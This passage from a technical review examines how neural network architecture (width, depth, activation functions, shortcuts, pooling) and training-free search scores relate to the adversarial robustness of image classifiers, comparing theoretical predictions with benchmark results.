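| Input to the random forest | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
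|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 scores | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Most important score alone | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.31 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

Lukasik and colleagues conclude that one score is enough to predict clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. This conclusion depends on the dataset, though. On ImageNet16-120, which consists of photographs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, a single score predicted accuracy under APGD (R² = 0.64) slightly better than it predicted clean accuracy (R² = 0.61).

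The random forest also needed data from more than 5,000 networks, 80% of the total, that had already been trained and attacked. It would save work only if it also predicted robustness accurately in a new search space, which the experiment did not test.

### Tests on networks with adversarial training

Wu and colleagues trained the same 6,466 networks adversarially for 50 epochs, against seven-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. They compared the results with those of Jung and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, the table shows how well four other rankings agree with the ranking by PGD accuracy at 8/255 after adversarial training. The last column converts the Spearman coefficient using the normal approximation.

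| Ranking by | Spearman coefficient | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 | 95% |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 | 93% |
| FGSM accuracy after ordinary training | 0.937 | 89% |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 | 63% |

A designer who plans to use adversarial training would therefore learn much more from a network's clean accuracy after ordinary training than from its resistance to PGD at that stage. Most of the earlier tests used robustness after ordinary training as the target, which makes them weaker evidence for or against any score.

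The table also sets a high standard for robustness scores, because clean accuracy after ordinary training ranks candidates far better than any published score. Adversarial training takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training in the setup of Feng and colleagues, so a designer could rank candidates by clean accuracy in less than a tenth of the time needed to train them all adversarially. The coefficient of 0.97 does overstate how much clean accuracy helps in choosing among the best candidates. Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings agree closely for weak networks but less well at the top. Selecting by clean accuracy still lost little in practice. A local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network, reached 47.8% PGD accuracy when it selected by clean accuracy and 48.1% when it selected by PGD accuracy. The best network in the whole space reached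 48.2%.

Wu and colleagues also ran four search methods that need no training. Three of them found networks with 47.1% or 47.2% PGD accuracy, and the fourth, NASI, found one with only 37.9%. Random search also reached 47.1%, but it looked up the trained accuracy of 150 networks, which would take about 275 GPU hours without the benchmark. The three better methods therefore saved a lot of computation, but the PGD accuracy of the networks they found was about one percentage point below that of the best network.

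Ha and colleagues' score is one of the few that have been compared directly with parameter count. On 500 adversarially trained networks, its Spearman correlation with PGD accuracy was 0.501, compared with 0.429 for parameter count. Under the normal approximation, the score would correctly rank 67% of pairs of networks by robustness, and parameter count would correctly rank 65%. Choosing the top-scoring network from 1,000 candidates would give about the same robustness, on average, as training 13 random candidates and keeping the best. Choosing by parameter count would match the best of about eight. The score adds some information, but parameter count alone provides most of its predictive power.

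### Larger search spaces

White and colleagues warn that zero-cost proxies may be unreliable in larger search spaces. The main evidence on robustness comes from Feng and colleagues, who adversarially trained 223 networks from the DARTS space, which has more kinds of operation and far more possible cells than NAS-Bench-201. Their score had a tau of about 0.3, meaning it ordered about 65% of pairs correctly. The highest positive correlation among the older scores was 0.23. With 223 networks, chance alone would typically shift tau by about 0.045, so the correlation is clearly real, but the lead over the older scores is less certain.

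The main comparison leaves out parameter count, an important omission. In a sample of 1,000 networks, the 100 that scored highest mostly had many operations with trainable weights and few without, so the score may partly measure size.

Feng and colleagues also used the score to choose one of 1,000 networks, which they then trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.97%, compared with 48.14% for the network selected by Ha and colleagues' score and 48.52% for a network from P-DARTS, a search method that considers only clean accuracy. The network Feng and colleagues chose was thus about 1.5 points more accurate under attack than the P-DARTS network, while the one selected by Ha and colleagues' score was about 0.4 points less accurate.

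In this experiment, the network that Feng's score selected had 52.75% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the runner-up had 52.18%. A difference of this size is hard to interpret when only one network represents each method. In another of their comparisons, selecting with the same score gave 52.00%.

The advantage also varied between datasets. After retraining on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the network selected by the score was less accurate under PGD than the P-DARTS network (15.7% against 22.7%). On the full ImageNet, the selected network reached 12.0%, compared with 9.7% to 10.7% for networks chosen by three rival methods.

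### Whether the theory explains the scores

A score can predict robustness even if the theory behind it is wrong. An experiment therefore supports the theory only if it measures the quantity the theory uses, and the kernel scores mostly replace that quantity with something easier to compute.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of very wide networks with L layers after lazy training on N examples. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, and a term that shrinks as N grows, the error is at most

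L · √( yᵀK⁻¹y / N ),

where y is the list of labels (±1) and K is a kernel table. The choice of table depends on how many attacks are involved. For clean accuracy after ordinary training, it is the table for clean images. For clean accuracy after adversarial training, or robust accuracy after ordinary training, the images in the table have been through one attack. For robust accuracy after adversarial training, they have been through two attacks in a row, both aimed at the untrained network. The expression under the root is small if the labels follow the combinations that the network learns quickly.

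The bound depends on the activation function, shortcut pattern and filter size, but not on width, because K is the kernel at infinite width. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that lazy training cannot fully explain the success of practical networks.

Search methods usually simplify the bound by using only the smallest eigenvalue λ of K. Since yᵀK⁻¹y is at most N/λ, the bound becomes L/√λ, which no longer contains the number of examples N. This bound is too large to guarantee anything. An error rate never exceeds one, so the bound is informative only if λ exceeds L², which is 9 for three layers. But λ cannot exceed the average squared length of the weight gradients, which is about 1.2 for a three-layer ReLU network with a shortcut and the theorem's starting weights. The eigenvalue might still rank networks correctly, but the theorem does not show this.

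The measurements agree with the theory in one respect. Kernel scores from perturbed images correlated better with accuracy after adversarial training than scores from clean images did. However, Wu and colleagues did not compute the smallest eigenvalue. They estimated it by the Frobenius norm of the table, while Feng and colleagues use the mean entry. The two-image example shows how badly these substitutes can fail:

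| Entry off the diagonal | Smallest eigenvalue | Mean entry | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

When the two images' gradients become more similar, the smallest eigenvalue falls but both substitutes rise, so a correlation between a substitute and robust accuracy is not evidence that the eigenvalue matters.

The derivation by Feng and colleagues has a related problem, because a change of sign reverses its prediction. It starts from a lazy-training bound, under which the squared error on perturbed images after time t is at most exp(−λt) times its starting value, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel for perturbed images. A larger λ should therefore mean more robustness. To avoid generating perturbed images, they replace −λ with the smallest eigenvalue for clean images but give it a positive sign, so their score penalises a large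 eigenvalue.

They justify the reversal by citing an observed negative correlation with robust accuracy and the known conflict between clean and robust accuracy, and they add a theoretical analysis in an appendix. But the benchmark of Wu and colleagues shows little sign of this conflict, since networks rank almost identically on the two accuracies. The negative correlation might instead come from using the mean entry, which can move in the opposite direction to the eigenvalue.

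An older score called MGM, which also uses the mean of the kernel, had a tau of −0.29 on the same 223 networks. Reversing the sign of MGM would give a tau of 0.29, almost as high as the new score's. The curvature factor may therefore contribute little to the prediction.

The curvature factor also has weak theoretical support. It is a proxy for the initial loss on perturbed images, but the theorem connecting the two requires the input gradient to point nearly along the direction of greatest curvature. Feng and colleagues cite an alignment of 0.90 for a network after adversarial fine-tuning but only 0.43 before it, and their score uses untrained networks. The step of 50 is also very long. It shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.9, whereas an attack of size 8/255 shifts them by 0.03, or by about 0.13 if the pixel values are first rescaled to a standard deviation of one.

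Measurements on untrained networks can miss how shortcuts affect training. Most of the 100 networks that scored highest with Feng's method had no shortcuts within their cells. Feng and colleagues say the score may misjudge such networks because their gradients can vanish during training. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, most of the ten most robust networks had a shortcut from the cell's input to its output. This fits the theory of Kumano and colleagues, in which shortcuts make a network more sensitive before training but keep it trainable under attack.

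## Width, depth and activations in adversarially trained networks

Controlled experiments can show which design choice made a network robust, which even an accurate score cannot do because it ranks whole networks. In these experiments, researchers change one choice at a time, train every version adversarially and then attack the trained networks. Most of the large experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2023.

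Most of these studies use CIFAR-10 and wide residual networks with batch normalisation. WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. It has three stages of five residual blocks, and each block has two convolutions and a shortcut. The signal has 32 by 32 positions and 160 channels in the first stage, 16 by 16 and 320 in the second, and 8 by 8 and 640 in the third. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

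### Cutting the last stage and cutting the first

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* tested depth by training 125 versions of WRN-34-10, with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each of the three stages. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under 20-step PGD varied by about 6 percentage points, and some of them were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and 22 million parameters. The standard WRN-34-10, with 46 million, ranked 45th.

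Removing blocks from the first or second stage steadily lowered robust accuracy, but removing them from the third raised it. Reducing width had similar effects. Narrowing the third stage from ten times to four times the basic width raised robust accuracy from about 52% to 55%. It also removed almost two-thirds of the network's parameters, because the third stage holds about three-quarters of them. But removing the third stage entirely lowered robust accuracy to about 2 points below that of the standard network.

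The same paper's theorem does not predict this pattern. Its bound on the network's steepest slope has one factor per layer, and each factor grows with the square root of the width. If the weight variance stays fixed, narrowing a stage to 40% of its width multiplies the factor of each of its ten layers by √0.4, and the whole bound by about 0.01. The reduction is the same whichever of the three stages is narrowed, apart from small differences where stages meet.

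Measurements on the trained networks show why the bound is a poor guide. Narrowing the first stage made that stage's output less sensitive to attacks, but not the output of the whole network. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but did not improve robust accuracy. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients* suggests that the third stage has the most direct effect because it is closest to the output.

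Zhu et al. and Kumano et al. give every hidden layer the same width, so their formulas cannot express a difference in width between early and late layers. Bartlett et al. and Montanari and Wu allow the widths to vary, but their theorems do not rank the resulting networks.

The next table shows what happened when the experimenters kept the proportions 10 : 10 : 4 and scaled all three stages together.

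| Width factors by stage | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 (standard) | 46 | about 52 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.1 | 50.9 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 | 54.1 |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17 | 55.0 |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38 | 55.3 |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68 | 55.4 |

A network with less than a tenth as many parameters as the standard network was more robust. Above 17 million parameters, extra width added almost no robustness, whereas Kumano and colleagues measured steep gains for much smaller networks on MNIST.

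### Depth against width at equal computation

Two networks with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation, because a weight in the first stage acts at 1,024 positions of the image and a weight in the third stage at only 64. The widest network in the table has about as many parameters as the standard WRN-34-12. Both were trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the prediction, and the widest network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.5%, against 51.8% for WRN-34-12. But it needs 19.1 billion operations per image, compared with 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. This concern doesn't apply to the 10, 10, 4 network, which has fewer parameters and needs fewer operations than WRN-34-12.

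Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind the 2021 bound, took computation into account in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They first trained 343 networks with different depths and 512 with different widths on CIFAR-10. Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy. The distribution of depth and width across the stages mattered more, and the best networks again had a small last stage. On average, the ratio between their three stages was 2 : 2 : 1 for the number of blocks and 2 : 2.5 : 1 for the width factor.

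Huang and colleagues then held computation fixed and varied the balance between depth and width. They measured this balance by dividing a network's number of blocks by the number of blocks plus the sum of its width factors. Robust accuracy rose until this ratio reached about 0.7, then fell rapidly. The popular WRN-70-16 has 33 blocks and width factors totaling 48, for a ratio of 0.41. The smallest network built to the new proportions has 35 blocks and width factors totaling 15, for a ratio of 0.7. It was more robust than WRN-70-16 with a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the computation.

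Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet. They divided the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks and averaged the result over all stages except the last. The most robust networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50. Reducing ResNet-50's average to about 9, while keeping almost the same number of parameters, raised its accuracy under 10-step PGD from 30.6% to 33.9%. The standard deviation over repeated runs was at most 0.15 points.

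Kumano and colleagues use trainability theory to recommend quadrupling the width of a vanilla network when its depth doubles, whereas these experiments favour networks that are deeper and narrower than the usual designs. These findings do not directly conflict, because the tested networks have shortcuts, and the theory predicts that depth has only a small effect in such networks. Training became unstable when Peng and colleagues made the ratio of width to depth very small. This resembles the failure that the theory predicts for deep, narrow networks, but the theory predicts it only for networks without shortcuts, and these networks had them.

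### Width and the strength of the penalty

A comparison of widths also depends on how strongly training penalises sensitivity. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a loss of the form

loss on clean images + λ × penalty for changes under attack.

Researchers often choose λ on a small network and reuse it for larger ones. The table shows the results for λ = 6, the usual value, and for the best of six values at each width. A prediction is stable if the attack does not change it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and stable.

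| Width factor | λ | Correct on clean images (%) | Stable (%) | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

With λ tuned, doubling the width factor from 5 to 10 makes the network 0.8 points more robust, which is several times the variation between runs. With λ fixed at 6, the extra width appears to give no benefit. The best λ doubles from 9 to 18 as the width factor grows from 1 to 10.

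Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to steeper slopes. They found that the largest gradients near the training images were larger in wider networks, which is consistent with their bound, since it increases with width. However, a wider network need not be less stable. In the last two rows of the table, the networks with width factors 5 and 10 are equally stable, and the wider one classifies more clean images correctly.

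Trying six values of λ on the widest network took 192 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues therefore propose tuning λ on a narrow network and recording the ratio between the two parts of the loss at the end of training. They then adjust λ throughout the training of a wide network to maintain that ratio. This method took 50 GPU hours in total and gave 56.5% robust accuracy, as good as the full search.

These results also affect how to interpret the stage-width experiments, which used fixed training settings. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients* presents a narrower last stage as an alternative to a stronger penalty. If both address the same problem, tuning λ separately for each network could reduce the narrower stage's advantage.

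### Activation functions

ReLU's slope jumps from zero to one when its input turns positive, while the slopes of smooth alternatives change gradually. The most successful smooth alternative in these experiments is SiLU, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The theory of random networks gives little reason to choose between ReLU and SiLU. In the formula for very wide two-layer networks with inputs of length √d, the median flip distance is 0.67 for ReLU and 0.65 for SiLU. Without the constant part of the output, it is 0.56 for ReLU and 0.61 for SiLU. ReLU has the larger distance only when the constant part is included, and neither difference exceeds about 10%.

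In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) found a much larger effect. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single-step attack and tested it with 200-step PGD. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%.

They also separated the effect on training from the effect on the network's function, using a smoothed version of ReLU, log(1 + e^(10x))/10, which is nearly identical to ReLU except near zero. In the first three modified versions below, the network still computes its output with ReLU and uses the smooth function's slopes only to compute gradients during training.

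| Where the smooth function replaces ReLU | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33.0 |
| Gradients for finding perturbations | 34.5 |
| Gradients for updating the weights | 35.8 |
| Both kinds of gradient | 36.9 |
| Both kinds of gradient and the network's output | 38.7 |

Better gradients during training produced 3.9 points of the 5.7-point gain. The network in the fourth row is an ordinary ReLU network that is more robust only because it has different weights, so a theorem about flip distances at random weights cannot account for such a gain. Extra computation did not produce a similar improvement. Doubling the number of attack steps during training gained only 0.6 points with ReLU, and training for twice as long lost 1.8 points.

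The size of the gain depends on the training settings. Peng and colleagues also replaced ReLU with SiLU in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the same perturbation size but a different training schedule and a 10-step attack. Robust accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, from 30.6% to 34.1%. Versions of SiLU with trainable parameters did worse than plain SiLU.

Huang and colleagues found no consistent gain from smooth activation functions on smaller images. With a suitable weight decay (the ℓ2 penalty on the weights) for each activation function and 100 epochs of training, ReLU matched or beat the smooth functions in most combinations of dataset and network size. When they trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with larger batches and averaged the weights over time, SiLU beat ReLU. The smooth functions also needed the trainable parameters of batch normalisation to be excluded from the weight decay. A designer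 therefore cannot choose an activation function separately from the training procedure.

The number of activations also affects robustness. ResNet-50 applies one after each of the three convolutions in a block. When Peng and colleagues kept only one per block, the average robust accuracy fell to 24.8%. The formula for random two-layer networks suggests the opposite, because without the constant part, no activation has a longer flip distance than a linear function.

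### First layers, pooling and shortcuts

ResNet-50 shrinks its input quickly. Its first layer halves the resolution by applying 7 × 7 filters at every second position, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring signals, then halves it again. Peng and colleagues tried several replacements for these opening layers and left the rest of the network unchanged. They trained all versions on ImageNet with the single-step method.

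| First layers | Accuracy under 10-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|
| 7 × 7 filters, then max-pooling (standard) | 30.6 |
| 4 × 4 patches without overlap | 31.7 |
| 4 × 4 patches, moved by 3 pixels | 32.4 |
| 4 × 4 patches, moved by 2 pixels | 32.8 |
| 4 × 4 patches, moved by 1 pixel | 33.2 |
| 7 × 7 filters, second halving postponed to the first block | 33.1 |

Robust accuracy rose steadily as the patches overlapped more. Daniely's rotation argument does not cover overlapping patches, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts it. But non-overlapping patches, the most convenient case for the proof, were less robust in practice.

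Widening the first layer from 64 to 96 channels raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points and added only 0.01 million parameters. Narrowing it to 32 channels lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points. These results agree with the finding that width helps more in early layers than in late ones.

The last row of the table is relevant to the pooling factor of De Palma and colleagues. Postponing the second halving leaves the total reduction in pixels unchanged, so their guarantee is the same for both versions, but robust accuracy differed by 2.5 points. Because the experiment did not vary the total amount of pooling, which is the quantity in the theorem, it shows only that the place and kind of pooling also matter.

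Evidence on shortcut (residual) connections is mostly indirect because nearly all large robust networks have them. Huang and colleagues started from earlier experiments in which these connections improved robustness, and tested finer variations. In one, they applied the activation before each convolution instead of after it, which leaves the shortcut path free of activations, as in the model of Kumano and colleagues. This improved robust accuracy substantially for blocks with two convolutions, but only slightly for blocks with three.

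A second test added a shortcut around an existing squeeze-and-excitation module, which averages each channel over the image and uses the averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others. In a network of 265 million parameters, the plain module lowered accuracy under the strong Carlini–Wagner attack from 55.1% to 54.5%. With the shortcut, accuracy rose to 56.0%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the plain module suppresses or amplifies channels too much, and that the shortcut limits this.

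On ImageNet, however, the module raised robust accuracy by 2 points without an extra shortcut. Peng and colleagues think the results differ because they compressed the module's channel averages four times less. The benefit of a shortcut may therefore depend on the details of the part it bypasses.

### Architecture compared with size and data

Peng and colleagues combined the new proportions, the slower shrinking of the image, squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU in one redesign. On CIFAR-10, they compared it with standard networks under several training methods, some of which added images generated by a diffusion model. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent.

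| Training images | WRN-28-10 (37 million parameters) | Redesigned | WRN-70-16 (267 million parameters) | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 48.5 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| With 1 million generated images | 61.7 | 65.1 | 65.0 | 66.3 |
| With 50 million generated images | – | – | 70.7 | 71.1 |

For WRN-70-16, generated images and the training method that came with them added up to 20.5 points. Changing the architecture added between 0.4 and 1.9 points. No architectural change on CIFAR-10 came close to the gain from the new data and training method, though the data alone may not account for all of that gain because the training methods differ in more than the images.

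Architecture can still save a lot of computation. With a million generated images, the redesigned small network was as robust as a standard network seven times its size. The advantage shrank as size and data grew, and the last gain of 0.4 points is too small to interpret without repeated runs. Increasing the network's size helped more when there was more data. Moving from the small standard network to the large one gained 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 3.4 points with a million generated images.

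The redesign helped more on ImageNet, where all networks trained without extra images. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 44.1% with 26 million parameters, while a standard wide network with 127 million reached 42.0%. These experiments do not show whether large amounts of generated data would shrink the advantage, as they did on CIFAR-10.

These figures come from a period of rapid progress, much of it due to changes in training and data. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' best network without extra data reached 54.7% under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues reached 61.1% without external or generated images, and 63.7% with 500,000 external images, which placed seventh on the RobustBench ranking in December 2022. Peng and colleagues' 71.1% led that ranking in 2023.

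### Evolving a network without adversarial training

All these experiments measure the combined effect of architecture and adversarial training. *NERO-Net* (2026) argues that this hides what the architecture contributes by itself, and searches for networks that resist attacks after ordinary training. The search starts from NSGA-Net, a network found by an earlier evolutionary search. In each of 100 generations, it makes four altered copies of the current best network, trains each for at most 30 minutes, and keeps the best network for the next generation. Five independent runs evaluated 400 candidates each.

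A candidate's fitness combines its clean accuracy C with its accuracy A under FGSM on the images it classifies correctly:

17CA / (C + 16A).

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which clean accuracy has sixteen times the weight of accuracy under attack. The best candidate had C = 87.5% and A = 33.3%, for a fitness of 0.80. The search uses FGSM because stronger attacks would reduce nearly every candidate's accuracy under attack to zero, making it impossible to compare their robustness.

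The table compares the starting network with the evolved one after full training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack again counts only images the network classifies correctly without an attack. The ℓ2 attacks may change an image by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm.

| Training and test | NSGA-Net (%) | Evolved network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean images | 95.6 | 93.5 |
| Ordinary, FGSM | 39.7 | 47.9 |
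| Ordinary, 20-step PGD | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial, clean images | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack in ℓ∞ | 47.1 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial, two AutoAttack components in ℓ2 | 60.8 | 71.0 |

After ordinary training, the evolved network led NSGA-Net by 8 points under FGSM but by almost nothing under a stronger attack. After adversarial training, it was 7 points worse than NSGA-Net in ℓ∞, the norm that guided the search. Over all test images, it classified 34% correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 40% for NSGA-Net.

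The evolved network has 27 million parameters and NSGA-Net has 3 million. *NERO-Net* suggests that the larger network needed more data, longer training and its own settings, which Wu and colleagues' results on λ make plausible. The evolved network also leads by 10 points in ℓ2, so it is not worse in both norms. But the search did not optimise for adversarial training or ℓ2 attacks, so its results did not predict the loss in one norm or the gain in the other.

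### Predictions and results

The large experiments above did not vary initialisation. Their networks use batch normalisation, which cancels much of the effect of the starting scale, so the gains seen in small networks with smaller starting weights may not carry over. The table compares the theory's predictions for each design choice with the experimental results.

| Design choice | What random-network theory predicts | What experiments show | Agreement |
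|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Bounds on sensitivity disagree about its effect; trainability theory favours wide networks | Wider networks are more robust if the penalty is retuned, but a narrower last stage also helps | Partial; theorems with uniform layers cannot express the effect of position |
| Depth | Little effect on typical flip distances; deep, narrow vanilla networks become untrainable under attack | At equal computation, deeper and narrower residual networks do better, up to a limit | Partial, mainly at the extremes |
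| Activation | ReLU and SiLU differ by about 10% at most, in either direction | SiLU gains 3.5 to 9.3 points on ImageNet; on smaller images the result depends on training | No; much of the gain arises during training |
| Initialisation | Scale has no effect on untrained ReLU networks; smaller weights help after training in directions without data | Large effects in some small networks | Partial in small networks; untested in large ones |
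| Shortcuts | They keep deep networks trainable under attack | Most of the best networks have them, and some added shortcuts help | Yes, in direction |
| Pooling | The guarantee depends only on the total reduction in pixels | Postponing one reduction gains 2.5 points with the same total | No for placement; untested for the total |
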